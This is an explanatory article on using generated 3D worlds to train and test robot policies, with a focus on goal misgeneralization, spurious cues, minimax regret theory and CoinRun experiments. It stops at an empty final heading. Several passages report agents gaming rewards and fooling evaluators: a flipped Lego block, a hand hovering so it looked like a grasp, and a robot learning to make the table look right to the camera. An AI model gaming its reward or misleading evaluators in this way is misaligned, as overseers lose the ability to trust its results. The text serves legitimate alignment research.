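# Generated 3D worlds as training and test environments for embodied agents

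## Agents, wrong goals and four kinds of artificial world

Generated 3D worlds are artificial environments that software builds from written rules, a text prompt or pictures of a real place. Robotics researchers use them to train and test robots, mostly because real trials are slow and expensive. A real attempt takes equipment, energy and often a person to reset the scene, and a failed one may damage something, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning. But even after practice in thousands of artificial rooms, a robot may have learned something that only coincided with the task in those rooms, instead of the task its builders intended.

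An embodied agent is a program that perceives and acts through a real or simulated body, such as a robot arm or a game character. Its policy is the learned rule that turns observations, such as camera images and joint positions, into actions. Engineers train policies in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and receives a reward, a number that scores what it did, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to collect more reward. In imitation learning, engineers train the policy to reproduce recorded demonstrations, often from a person who steers the robot remotely. The training distribution is the range of scenes the agent meets during training and how often it meets each one.

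Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA builds on a neural network that has already learned from images and text. It takes camera images and a written instruction as input and outputs movements, which *RoboThink* (2026) describes as chunks of actions output in real time. Because the instruction states the intended goal, researchers can compare it with what the robot does.

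### The mug by the sink

Suppose a household robot is trained to fetch a mug, and the mug is by the sink in 98 of every 100 training kitchens. Fetching the mug and fetching whatever is by the sink would fit that training about equally well. The second is a proxy goal, meaning a goal that differs from the intended one but calls for the same behaviour in most training scenes. The sink is a spurious cue, meaning a feature that goes with the right action in training but does not make that action right.

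If the robot enters a kitchen where the mug is on the windowsill and a glass stands by the sink, it might drive to the sink, pick up the glass and deliver it. This would be goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new setting still acts competently but pursues something other than its training goal. Stopping halfway across the floor and closing its gripper on air would instead be a capability failure, in which the agent does nothing effective and an observer cannot infer any goal from its behaviour. The kitchen with the glass is a distinguishing scene, meaning one where pursuing the proxy goal earns clearly less reward than pursuing the intended goal. A kitchen with the mug back by the sink would not distinguish the two goals, even if its tiles and lamps were new.

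A wrongly written reward is a different fault from goal misgeneralization. If the builders had rewarded the robot whenever its gripper closed near the sink, it could have received the full reward without holding anything. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) collected around 60 real cases of this kind, which they call *specification gaming*. In one, the task was to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and the reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. More varied scenes would not have helped, because flipping the block would be rewarded in every scene. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct, but the training scenes also fit a second interpretation of it.

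### Cues that misdirect and cues that disable

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines the distinction formally. It compares two probabilities for the path $\tau$ that an agent follows through a test scene. The first, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, is the probability of that path for an agent that pursues some goal, averaged over many possible goals. The second, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, is its probability for a policy that optimizes nothing, averaged over many such policies. The policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little test reward and, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new scene, if necessary after a little tuning. Under this condition, a robot that could not lift a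 mug off a windowsill has a capability failure even if it delivers the glass neatly. Both definitions describe behaviour, without supposing that the agent wants anything.

Shah and colleagues showed both failures with one agent in a 3D world. The agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and during training a partner bot went ahead of it in that order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map. With a new partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed capably around the obstacles and kept collecting penalties, even though its observations included the reward. Doing nothing would have scored about zero, so the competent failure here lowered the agent's score more than getting stuck did.

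A robot arm running a modern VLA has since done much the same. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tuned a VLA called π0 on two sets of real demonstrations. Instruction C always came with camera viewpoint A, and instruction D with viewpoint B. The arm carried out C when it was given instruction D under viewpoint A. A crossed test like this one pairs a task with a cue that accompanied a different task in training. The shortcut rate is the share of crossed tests in which the agent attempts the task associated with the cue instead of the one instructed.

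Xing and colleagues trace the behaviour to a statistical condition. Call $u$ the factors that ought to determine the action and $v$ everything else in the scene. A policy takes a shortcut when its actions depend on $v$, and it has the opportunity whenever the two are not independent in training:

$$p_{\text{train}}(u,v) \neq p_{\text{train}}(u)\,p_{\text{train}}(v)$$

For the fetching robot, $u$ is the mug's position and $v$ is the sink's. The mug's position has to vary independently of the sink's, but the sink itself can stay.

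An agent that relies on a cue can also lose its ability to do the task when that cue changes. *Mimic Intent, Not Just Trajectories* (2026) reports success rates on a benchmark that shifts one condition at a time. When the camera moves, the VLA OpenVLA succeeds in 0.8% of trials and π0 in 13.8%. A policy trained with only one camera position may reach for the wrong spot. Success rates don't show what the arm did instead, so telling a wrong goal from a lost skill requires looking at the behaviour itself. Findings on this differ. *From Intention to Execution* (2025) found that VLAs often pursued the right goal in unfamiliar conditions but failed to carry it out. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), models continued with the original task after the instruction had named a new target.

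Sometimes a robot learns to associate a cue with a way of doing the task rather than with the goal. In a bookshelf task from *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a real robot must pull out a book either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lies on top. In the demonstrations, each kind of pull appeared mostly with one background colour. An automatic method identified horizontal pulls against a white background as the demonstrations that caused failures, and rebalancing the data raised the success rate to 84%.

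### Four ways to make a world

Every artificial world has to return an observation when an agent acts. World Labs, a company that makes 3D world generators, describes this cycle in *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026). An action changes the state of the world, meaning every object with its position, velocity and properties, and the agent then receives a partial view of that state. Artificial worlds differ in whether they keep an explicit state and in what computes the next state.

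Procedural generation builds a scene from written rules and random numbers, and the stored description can be very small. *EnvDreamer* (2026) specifies each indoor scene as a compact program with a fixed seed, the number that starts the random draws, so the same seed always rebuilds the same rooms. *RFW-A* (2026) describes how a program builds a single object with moving parts. The program draws the free choices from the seed, computes the dimensions that follow from them, and assembles an object with a visible surface, a collision shape and joints. A physics engine then simulates the scene in small time steps. At each step it finds which shapes touch, solves for contact and friction forces, and moves every body accordingly. Editing the scene means changing a rule or a number. A short program can compute the success signal directly from the state by reading the mug's coordinates and checking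 whether it has arrived.

MolmoSpaces (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) is a current example. It holds more than 230,000 indoor scenes, over half of them houses generated by rules, and runs in several physics engines. The developers let each scene settle for about 20 simulated seconds, removed objects that kept jittering, and tested whether loose objects rose at least 5 cm under an upward force.

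A captured scene is a 3D copy of a real place made from photographs, video or depth scans. The copy may be a mesh (a surface of small polygons) or a set of Gaussian splats (soft coloured blobs that a renderer blends into an image). *3D Generation for Embodied AI and Robotic Simulation* (Ye, Mao and colleagues, 2026) explains that each splat has a position, a shape, a colour and an opacity. Physics engines normally work on meshes, so a kitchen made only of splats looks right but has no surfaces for a robot to collide with. NVIDIA gives a recipe for combining the two in its simulator Isaac Sim, where a wheeled robot drives around a scene that is rendered from splats and uses a separate collider mesh for contact. The engine computes motion and success as in a procedural scene, but only for objects that someone has modelled separately, so a mug scanned as part of the counter cannot move.

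World Labs' captured-scene system is *Atlas* (2026), so far open only to selected partners. It reconstructs a place from as few as one photograph or more than a hundred, outputs point clouds or splats, and generates the colour and depth images that a simulated robot's sensors would record as it moved through the place. It also fills in whatever the photographs don't show. From one photograph of a garden, it invented the surrounding buildings; with two more, it depicted the whole scene accurately. Invented details are not evidence of how a robot will perform in a particular real house. *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes how World Labs rebuilds a whole task. The company also records the robot, its sensors and the objects, then plays the same actions in simulation and in reality and compares the outcomes.

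The distinction between copied and invented worlds is not sharp, because one tool can make both. World Labs' *Marble* (2025), the source of the kitchen in NVIDIA's recipe, makes a 3D world from a video or a sentence, and exports both kinds as splats or meshes.

Other systems use generative models for the objects and layout and leave motion to a physics engine. One example is *EmbodiedGen V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Given a request to put fruit on a plate, a language model lists the room, the main piece of furniture, the objects to handle and some distractors, and arranges them in a scene graph, a tree that records what stands on or inside what. Other models generate each object in 3D. A vision-language model estimates the object's size, mass and friction from rendered views, and an algorithm approximates its shape with convex pieces for collisions. The system places everything,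 lets the objects settle under gravity and saves a layout that six simulators can load. Because each object has its own entry, a user can ask in plain words to move one without changing the rest. *SceneSmith* (2026) also builds simulator-ready homes from text. WorldGen, a research system described in Meta's *Research Update*, turns a prompt into a walkable mesh world of 50 by 50 metres for game engines.

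The engine's state again supplies the success signal here, but a model may also have written the task, in which case the check can be wrong. Gao and colleagues report that 6 of 155 tasks generated by an earlier system, RoboGen, had faulty steps or rewards. The objects need checking too. In MolmoSpaces, 93.7% of tests on moving parts such as doors succeeded in rule-made houses, against 65.2% in scenes that a language model had helped lay out from the same stock of objects. EmbodiedGen V2 requires furniture to suit the room, so a kitchen counter goes in a kitchen, not a bedroom. Such rules make scenes believable, but they may also reproduce patterns, such as mugs near sinks, that a distinguishing scene has to break.

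A learned video world replaces the engine with a neural network that predicts, frame by frame, what an agent would see after each action. Google's Genie 3 is a current example. The developers store the network's weights, and the network generates each new frame from earlier frames and the latest action. World Labs, which makes simulators and argues that they matter more, classes Genie 3 as a renderer, a system that outputs pixels and holds no explicit 3D structure. A user can change the opening picture or the prompt, but the system stores no coordinates for the mug that a user could edit, or read to check the robot's claim that it has finished. A person or a second model has to judge success from the images, and such judges make mistakes. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' cases, a simulated hand hovered between the camera and the object, and a human evaluator mistook this for a grasp.

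### What training needs and what testing needs

The sim-to-real gap, the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and in reality, can be large even when the simulation is a careful copy. Gao and colleagues recount an older cabinet experiment in which a policy trained on an exact digital twin succeeded 100% of the time in simulation and 25% of the time on the real cabinet. Stronger domain randomization, which means training on scenes drawn at random from a fixed range of appearances, layouts or physical settings, raised real-world success to 55%. Training on "digital cousins", cabinets similar to the real one but not identical, raised it to 90%. More recently, World Labs has shown physical robots working for an hour without help on policies trained entirely in simulation, though these are the company's own demonstrations.

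Training needs relevant variation, meaning changes that stop the proxies from achieving the goal. The cabinet policy evidently lacked this rather than exactness. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) likewise argues that more data reduces shortcuts in VLAs only if it adds relevant variation. Domain randomization helps to the extent that it varies the right things. If ten thousand kitchens have random tiles, lamps and floor friction but the mug is always by the sink, the proxy goal still works. Langosco and colleagues' agents trained on endlessly varied levels of the game CoinRun, yet they still ran to the end of the level, where the coin had always been. Training can tolerate a fair amount of error, though, since one kitchen with a jammed drawer does little harm among thousands that work.

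Testing needs tighter control over single factors than training does, because somebody will draw a conclusion from each failure. To find out whether a robot fails because a mug is near the sink, a tester needs two kitchens that differ only in where the mug stands, and needs to run both again after the next update. If the lighting changed as well, a failure would have two possible causes. World Labs's standard is that a test world should rank policies correctly, show where they fail and predict whether an improvement will carry over to hardware. It need not reproduce real success rates exactly.

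Both uses also need some physical faithfulness, meaning that the world's motion, contact and geometry match reality, however real it looks. The degree needed depends on the task. Friction matters a lot when a robot grasps an object, but little when its arm moves through empty air. Poor physics can make a skill useless outside the simulator, and it can also create a proxy goal that rearranging the furniture won't expose. In OmniGibson, a household simulator that Gao and colleagues discuss, dirt disappears as soon as a tool touches it, so you can't tell a robot that scrubs a pan from one that only taps it in any scene there.

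## Theory: which variation separates a goal from its proxy

A robot can finish training with the habit of fetching whatever is by the sink only if scenes that penalize the habit are missing or rare. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) analyze how rare those scenes must be for such a habit to survive in agents that learn from reward. They prove two theorems, which show that training for a good average across a collection of scenes can leave the habit in place, while training against the worst scene in the same collection cannot, as long as some scenes expose the habit and the agent loses enough reward there by following it.

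### Scenes that expose a proxy

Let $R$ be the reward function for the intended goal and $\tilde R$ the one for the proxy. The expected return $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ receives on average in scene $\theta$, with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. Returns lie between 0 and 1.

A scene (Abdel Sadek and colleagues write "level") is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. It is $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best return under the intended goal. The kitchen with the mug by the sink is non-distinguishing, so it gives no training signal against the proxy. The kitchen with a glass there instead is distinguishing, because promptly delivering the glass is optimal for the proxy but gets no reward under the intended goal.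 The theorems don't cover scenes that fit neither definition, where some policies that are optimal for the proxy fall short of the best return under the intended goal, but none by more than $C$.

The danger arises when distinguishing scenes make up a larger share of the scenes the robot meets in deployment, $\beta$, than of those in training, $\alpha$. The worrying case is when $\alpha$ is close to 0 and $\beta$ is close to 1.

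### Why a good average can hide the proxy

Reinforcement learning usually aims for the highest average return over a fixed range of scenes, and so does domain randomization. No real training run reaches the maximum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues suppose that training stops at a policy whose average return is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best. They prove that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, at least one such policy is optimal for the proxy in deployment but falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best return there.

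The proof constructs such a policy. In every scene, the policy does what is best for the proxy. This loses nothing on the goal in non-distinguishing scenes, but in distinguishing scenes it is done in a way that loses more than $C$. The policy loses at most 1 in any scene, and distinguishing scenes make up only a share $\alpha$ of training, so its average in training falls short by at most $\alpha$, which is within the margin. In deployment, the same kind of loss has weight $\beta$.

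Suppose a program generates 10,000 homes and puts the mug by the sink in all but 50, where a glass is by the sink instead, so $\alpha$ is 0.005. A robot that fetches whatever is by the sink earns a return of 1 in each of the 9,950 homes with the mug there and 0 in each of the other 50, an average of 0.995. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best return can therefore produce this robot. If 40% of customers keep their mugs away from the sink, the robot will bring those customers the wrong thing.

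Generating ten million homes by the same rules would not help, because 50,000 of them would have the mug elsewhere and $\alpha$ would still be 0.005. The outcome depends on these homes' share of the training average. A developer who suspected that the sink was the proxy could raise that share by using the original 50 homes more often.

The condition $\alpha \le \varepsilon$ covers the largest possible loss. More generally, the proxy survives whenever $\alpha$ times its average loss in the distinguishing homes stays within the margin. If the robot brings the glass, goes back for the mug and loses only 0.3 through the delay, a margin of 0.01 allows up to 333 distinguishing homes in 10,000. Robots also tend to end up much further than 0.01 from a perfect score. With a margin of 0.05, even the robot that brings only the glass survives 5 distinguishing homes in every 100, more than the 2 in every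 100 kitchens of the earlier mug example.

The theorem shows that a proxy-pursuing policy exists among those where training might stop. Which policy a network settles on depends on the network and the training method, so training won't necessarily produce the wrong robot. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' grid-world games, agents did settle on the proxy when scenes that distinguish it from the goal were rare enough.

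### What changes when training targets the worst scene

Regret is how far a policy's return in a scene falls short of the best return possible there:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

In minimax regret training, an adversary picks the mix of scenes where the current policy's regret is largest, and training searches for the policy that minimizes this worst-case regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in deployment, whatever $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are.

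A policy that can see which scene it is in can act optimally in each one, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ under every mix of scenes, including the deployment mix.

In the mug example, the glass-fetching robot's average regret is 0.005, but its worst-case regret is 1, a hundred times the margin. An adversary would give it only the 50 awkward homes until it learned to look for the mug. The same would happen if there were only one such home. Nobody has to suspect the sink beforehand, because the adversary selects homes by regret, not by any particular proxy.

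This guarantee, too, bounds the loss, so it excludes a proxy only where pursuing that proxy loses more than $\varepsilon$. The same $\varepsilon$ is far stricter here than it was for the average. A robot within 0.01 of the best average may do very badly in a few homes with stiff cupboards, whereas a robot within 0.01 of the smallest worst-case regret has to be nearly perfect in every home. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse: any policy that stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under every possible mix of scenes is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest worst-case regret. The theorem therefore describes exactly which policies meet the requirement, but it does not show that anyone can train one. A worst-case regret of 0.3 is more plausible for a household robot. That would still rule out bringing the glass instead of the mug, which has a regret of 1, but not bringing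 the glass first and the mug afterwards.

Training against the lowest return gives weaker protection than training against the highest regret. If the mug is behind a locked door in one home, every policy earns 0 there, so the lowest return is 0 both for a robot that looks for mugs and for one that looks near sinks. Both robots also have zero regret in that home, so an adversary that maximizes regret instead selects homes where the two robots differ.

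The proof also assumes that the policy sees the whole scene, which a robot standing in a hallway does not. Suppose the mug is in one of two identical closed cupboards at opposite ends of the kitchen. The best policy for each home goes straight to the right cupboard, but no single policy can do that in both homes, so some regret is unavoidable. The guarantee then weakens from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon + g$, where $g$ is the amount by which the unavoidable regret in the hardest mix of homes exceeds the unavoidable regret in deployment. If the cupboard homes force a regret of 0.2 on every robot, the training objective does not reward reducing regret below 0.2 in ordinary homes, and a low-regret proxy could persist there. For this case, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest refining the rule so that it keeps improving the policy in the remaining scenes once it has dealt with the hardest ones.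 If the adversary is imperfect and can miss the worst mix by up to $\eta$, the bound also grows by $\eta$.

### How many random homes a tester needs

A tester who draws fresh homes from the same generator faces the same small $\alpha$. The chance of missing every distinguishing home in $n$ draws is $(1-\alpha)^n$, so a 95% chance of meeting at least one requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

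Testers need 598 homes when $\alpha = 0.005$ and 2,995 when $\alpha = 0.001$, or approximately $3/\alpha$. Six homes would be enough if testers could draw them from the customers, 40% of whom keep their mugs elsewhere. The source of the test homes can therefore matter much more than their number.

A robot with the wrong goal could still pass the test in a distinguishing home. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call such scenes "possibly" distinguishing because the definition requires only that some proxy-optimal policy does badly in them. If nothing stands by the sink, the proxy gives no reward, so every behaviour is equally good under it, including fetching the mug. If a robot follows the cue only half the time, the test would need 1,197 random homes, not 598, for a 95% chance that the robot goes wrong in at least one.

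The mistake can also be hard to see in the total score. Among 598 homes, about three will have the mug away from the sink. If the robot drops or misses the mug in 5% of homes anyway, the tester expects about 30 ordinary failures, give or take five, so three more would not stand out. To find the mistake, the tester has to check which homes the failures came from and what the robot did there.

A robot that delivers the glass may be pursuing whatever is by the sink, or it may have mistaken the glass for a mug, which is a fault in its vision. For this reason, Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured their agents' return under the proxy as well as under the true goal. A low true return combined with a high proxy return indicates a wrong goal. Testers also have to decide what counts as a low return. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues formally defined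 goal-directedness but not low reward. The constant $C$ fills that gap, though someone still has to choose its value.

Repeated choices are better evidence than a single failure. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes placing trained agents in unfamiliar environments with two objects and recording how often they choose each one. For the mug robot, a tester could put a glass, a plate and a sponge by the sink in turn, and move the mug between the windowsill, the table and the shelf. If the robot brings the sponge as readily as the glass, it is not confusing glasses with mugs. If it ignores the sponge and brings a glass from anywhere in the room, being near the sink does not explain its mistake.

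### How much a cue reveals about the task

Many VLAs learn from demonstrations, where there is no return against which to measure a shortfall. For these models, Xing and colleagues measure how far a training dataset departs from the required independence between cue and task. They treat the task-relevant factors $u$ and the irrelevant factors $v$ as random variables, and the dataset as a mixture of separately collected parts. They assume that $u$ and $v$ are independent within each part and that the parts are equal in size.

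Their measure uses entropy, $H$, which is the average number of yes-or-no questions, or bits, that it takes to pin down a variable's value. The mutual information $I(u,v)$ is the number of bits that someone who sees the cue already knows about the task. Xing and colleagues divide it by the average of the two entropies:

$$\overline{I}(u,v)=\frac{2I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}$$

Take two parts that share no cues and no tasks. In one, the robot handles cups in white kitchens, and in the other it handles cutlery in wooden kitchens. Xing and colleagues show that the normalized figure is then

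$$\overline{I}(u,v)=\frac{4}{C_{\text{diversity}}+4}$$

where $C_{\text{diversity}}$ is the sum of the four entropies inside the parts (two for the cue and two for the task), and has nothing to do with the constant $C$ above. They conclude that a lack of variety inside the parts strengthens spurious correlations.

The formula is correct, but it supports a weaker claim. The table gives the figures when each part has the same number of equally common cues and equally common tasks.

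| Cues and tasks in each part | $C_{\text{diversity}}$ | Normalized figure | Bits the cue carries about the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of each | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 4 of each | 8 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 16 of each | 16 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 256 of each | 32 | 0.11 | 1 |

The last column never changes, as Xing and colleagues' proof confirms. However many white kitchens there are, a white kitchen still indicates a task with cups. The normalized figure falls only because its denominator grows. With 256 tasks in each part, one bit is a smaller fraction of what the robot has to know. In a crossed test, the kitchen still indicates the wrong half of the tasks. More variety inside each part did reduce shortcuts in Xing and colleagues' robot experiments, so something other than the number of bits must explain the reduction. Perhaps a network learns to associate one white kitchen with cups more easily than 256 different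 ones.

Adding parts can make the problem worse. If $m$ equal parts share nothing, the cue carries $\log_2 m$ bits, which is 1 bit for two parts and 3.3 bits for ten. For example, if a developer gives each of ten tasks its own style of kitchen to add variety, the kitchen style perfectly identifies the task.

What removes the bit is overlap, meaning that the same cues and tasks appear in both parts. Xing and colleagues give an upper bound for this case:

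$$\overline{I}(u,v)\le \frac{4-k}{4-k+C_{\text{diversity}}}$$

Here $k$ is the sum of the frequencies of the shared values in each part, and it equals 4 when the parts share all their values. The bound is then 0, which would mean that the cue reveals nothing, but the cue can still be informative if the proportions differ between the parts. For example, suppose both parts contain white and wooden kitchens, and cups and cutlery. In one part, 90% of the kitchens are white and 90% of the tasks involve cups. In the other, both figures are 10%. Tasks in white kitchens then involve cups 82% of the time, and the cue carries about 0.32 bits about the task.

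The discrepancy comes from a step in the appendix. The proof sets every term that involves a shared value to zero, which is correct only if the value is equally frequent in both parts, and Xing and colleagues do not list this among their assumptions. A line of algebra gives the exact condition. Writing $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the frequencies in the two parts,

$$p(u,v)-p(u)\,p(v)=\tfrac14\,[p_1(u)-p_2(u)]\,[p_1(v)-p_2(v)]$$

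The dependence vanishes if either bracket is always zero, so a generator only needs to match either the kitchens or the tasks across batches. It can make mostly white kitchens for one batch and mostly wooden ones for another, as long as it draws the tasks in the same proportions for both. If both batches have the same mix of kitchens, their tasks can differ completely.

However, some dependence does not always lead to a shortcut. Suppose cups appear only in white kitchens and cutlery only in wooden ones, but half of the demonstrations in each kitchen involve a sponge. The kitchen still provides half a bit of information about the task. Xing and colleagues tried something similar on a real robot by adding a third object under both camera viewpoints, and they no longer saw shortcut behaviour. Mutual information measures how useful a shortcut could be, but whether the robot takes it depends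 on training.

### What a robust agent must have learned

Balancing one cue deals with only one shortcut. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that copes with every change of this general kind must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. Such a model is a map of which variables influence which others, together with the probabilities involved. It lets the agent predict the effects of a change, which correlations alone do not. For example, a robot may have seen in thousands of homes that mugs stand near drying racks, yet not know whether the mug will still be near the rack after the owner moves the rack.

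The changes in the theorem are local interventions, which alter one variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the others, such as moving the mug a metre to the left of where it would have been. The agent must also handle mixtures, in which one change happens with probability $q$ and another with probability $1-q$.

The online explanation *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition. To keep its reward high despite disturbances, an agent must know what directly causes the reward, and how. Disturbances also affect those direct causes through earlier causes, so the agent must know about these too, and so on back through the environment.

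The proof turns this into a procedure for inferring the model from the agent's decisions. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) works through a small example, adapted here to mugs. Suppose that people who wash up by hand leave the mug by the sink 70% of the time and on the windowsill otherwise. The robot chooses one of the two places and earns 1 if the mug is there. With probability $q$ it enters a hand-washing home, and with probability $1-q$ somebody has put the mug on the windowsill. Going to the sink succeeds with probability $0.7q$, and going to the windowsill with probability $1-0.7q$. The best choice switches where the two are equal, at $q = 5/7$. An observer who sees the robot switch at that point can calculate the 70% without inspecting the robot or visiting a home.

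The theorem holds under strict conditions:

- The agent has low regret under all mixtures of local interventions, on every variable in the environment.
- The agent knows which change has occurred. This makes the result stronger, since an agent that manages without the information could simply ignore it.
- Whoever reconstructs the model knows the reward function.
- No single policy is best under all circumstances, because otherwise the agent would not need to know anything about its surroundings.
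- The agent makes one decision, which does not affect the parts of the environment on which its reward depends.

The result holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as one where a variable changes how much the reward fluctuates but never its average. When regret is small, the error in the reconstructed model grows in proportion to the regret, and the model may omit weak causal links.

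Requiring a single decision without side effects excludes nearly everything a robot does, since even picking up a mug changes where the mug is. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) remove this restriction in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* and show how to apply the result to sequences of decisions by agents that see only part of their surroundings. The workshop version of their proof still requires optimal policies for every mixture of interventions and prior knowledge of the variables immediately around the decision.

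*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average, rather than in every case. It considers agents that choose between two bets about what will happen next, and shows that low average regret limits how often they can pick the worse one. If one bet succeeds 80% of the time and the other 20%, an agent with a regret of 3% picks the worse bet at most 4% of the time. An agent with low average regret over a suitable family of bets must therefore predict its environment well on average. As with the mug, it can still make serious errors in cases that carry little weight in the average. Nayebi also notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test.

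If a generator always moves the mug and the drying rack together, a robot has no reason to learn which object's position depends on the other's, and it may have no way to find out. Richens and Everitt stress that an agent cannot learn the causal structure from training data that do not determine it, whatever the reward. Rule-based worlds have a practical advantage here over plain recordings of real homes, because a developer can change the rule for the mug without changing the rule for the rack.

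However, an agent with a good causal model can still have the wrong goal. Richens and Everitt also prove that an accurate model is enough to find good policies for any reward that depends on the variables in it. A robot that knows exactly how mugs, racks and sinks affect one another can use that knowledge to find the mug, or to find whatever is by the sink. The robot shows that it has the right goal by achieving low regret under the intended reward when the mug is not by the sink.

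### Two assumptions behind the guarantees

All of this helps only if the generator can produce distinguishing scenes. The minimax guarantee covers only the scenes the adversary can choose from. If a generator's rules always place mugs by sinks, the adversary cannot find a home with regret 1, and the glass-fetching robot is optimal in every scene. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption. They mention simulators, generative models and learned world models as ways to reach a wide range of scenes, and acknowledge that developers may need other methods if every scene available before deployment is non-distinguishing. One such method is to have the agent ask an expert for help when its situation looks unfamiliar.

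The other assumption is that the reward is correct in those scenes. This is hard to ensure because developers write and debug a reward mostly on ordinary scenes, where a faulty check and a correct one agree. Suppose the success check tests whether the object that started by the sink has reached the table. The check works in 9,950 homes, but in the other 50 it rewards bringing the glass and marks bringing the mug as a failure. Minimax regret training would then make the robot worse. A robot that fetched the mug would have high regret in those 50 homes, so the adversary would keep choosing them until the robot learned to bring the glass.

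Reading the mug's coordinates would fix this check, but a learned video world has no coordinates, so its rewards depend on a person or a model judging images. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an agent that answers truthfully, by its own beliefs, when asked about things its developers cannot observe. This holds even if all the feedback in training is correct, because an agent that gives whatever answer the evaluators would accept earns the same feedback. A robot that learns from a camera's view of its work could likewise learn to make the table look right to the camera.

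## Experiments in procedurally generated games

Researchers can test the conditions of these theorems in video games. A program generates as many scenes, or levels, as they want, the reward is exact, and they control how often the intended goal differs from a proxy. Most of these games are two-dimensional, with simple graphics, so the experiments are better evidence of which kinds of variety matter than of how much variety a household robot would need.

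### How many levels an agent needs

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game for measuring how well agents cope with new levels. The character starts at the far left and must pass obstacles and enemies that kill on contact to reach a coin at the far right. Only the coin gives a reward. The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on unseen levels. With fewer than 4,000 training levels, agents did much better on the training levels than on new ones, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. Agents that trained on a new level in every episode, about two million levels in all, did best.

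The same group then built Procgen, a set of 16 generated games that includes CoinRun. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) reports that agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they performed as well on new levels as on the training levels. The researchers also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, as in most older video-game tests. These agents became competent at the first several levels of most games, but tests with levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

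Both studies drew their training and test levels from the same generator. In CoinRun, the coin was at the far right of every level, so an agent could get a perfect test score either by seeking the coin or by running to the right. A variant in the 2018 study, CoinRun-Platforms, scattered several coins at random, but the researchers used it only to confirm that agents overfit to small sets of levels.

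### What the agents pursued when the coin moved

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on 100,000 levels, ten times the number that had closed the gap between training and test performance in Procgen. They then tested the agents with the coin in random places that the agents could reach. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over pits skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

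Varying the layouts did not prevent this failure, and in one respect it made the failure possible. Langosco and colleagues list a diverse training environment among the preconditions for goal misgeneralization, because an agent that has seen only a few levels tends to memorize sequences of moves and fail in new levels. Agents trained on a hundred thousand layouts learned to cross almost any level, but they had no reason to look for the coin in any of them.

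When the researchers placed the coin in a random position in just 2% of the training levels (about 2,000), agents missed it far less often in the test. Higher percentages reduced the misses further.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a pool of about 100 million training levels, a thousand times as many as before. Agents trained with the coin always at the end still ran to the end. They scored nearly the same when the coin was invisible, which suggests that they were touching it only by accident. Langosco and colleagues' agents had missed the coin slightly less often than agents that couldn't see it would have. Shah and colleagues then let the coin appear anywhere in the last 20% of each training level. Agents trained this way also collected coins in the other 80%, where they had never seen one during training.

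A similar change worked less well in another of Langosco and colleagues' games, in which a mouse has to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the trained agents went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

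The difference may come from how much an agent loses by following each proxy. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin can lose the whole reward. A mouse that heads for the corner first ends up close to the cheese and loses only a few steps, so training does little to correct it. If this explanation is right, a robot would learn much less from having a mug moved from one side of the sink to the other than from having it moved to another room.

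### Finding out which proxy an agent has learned

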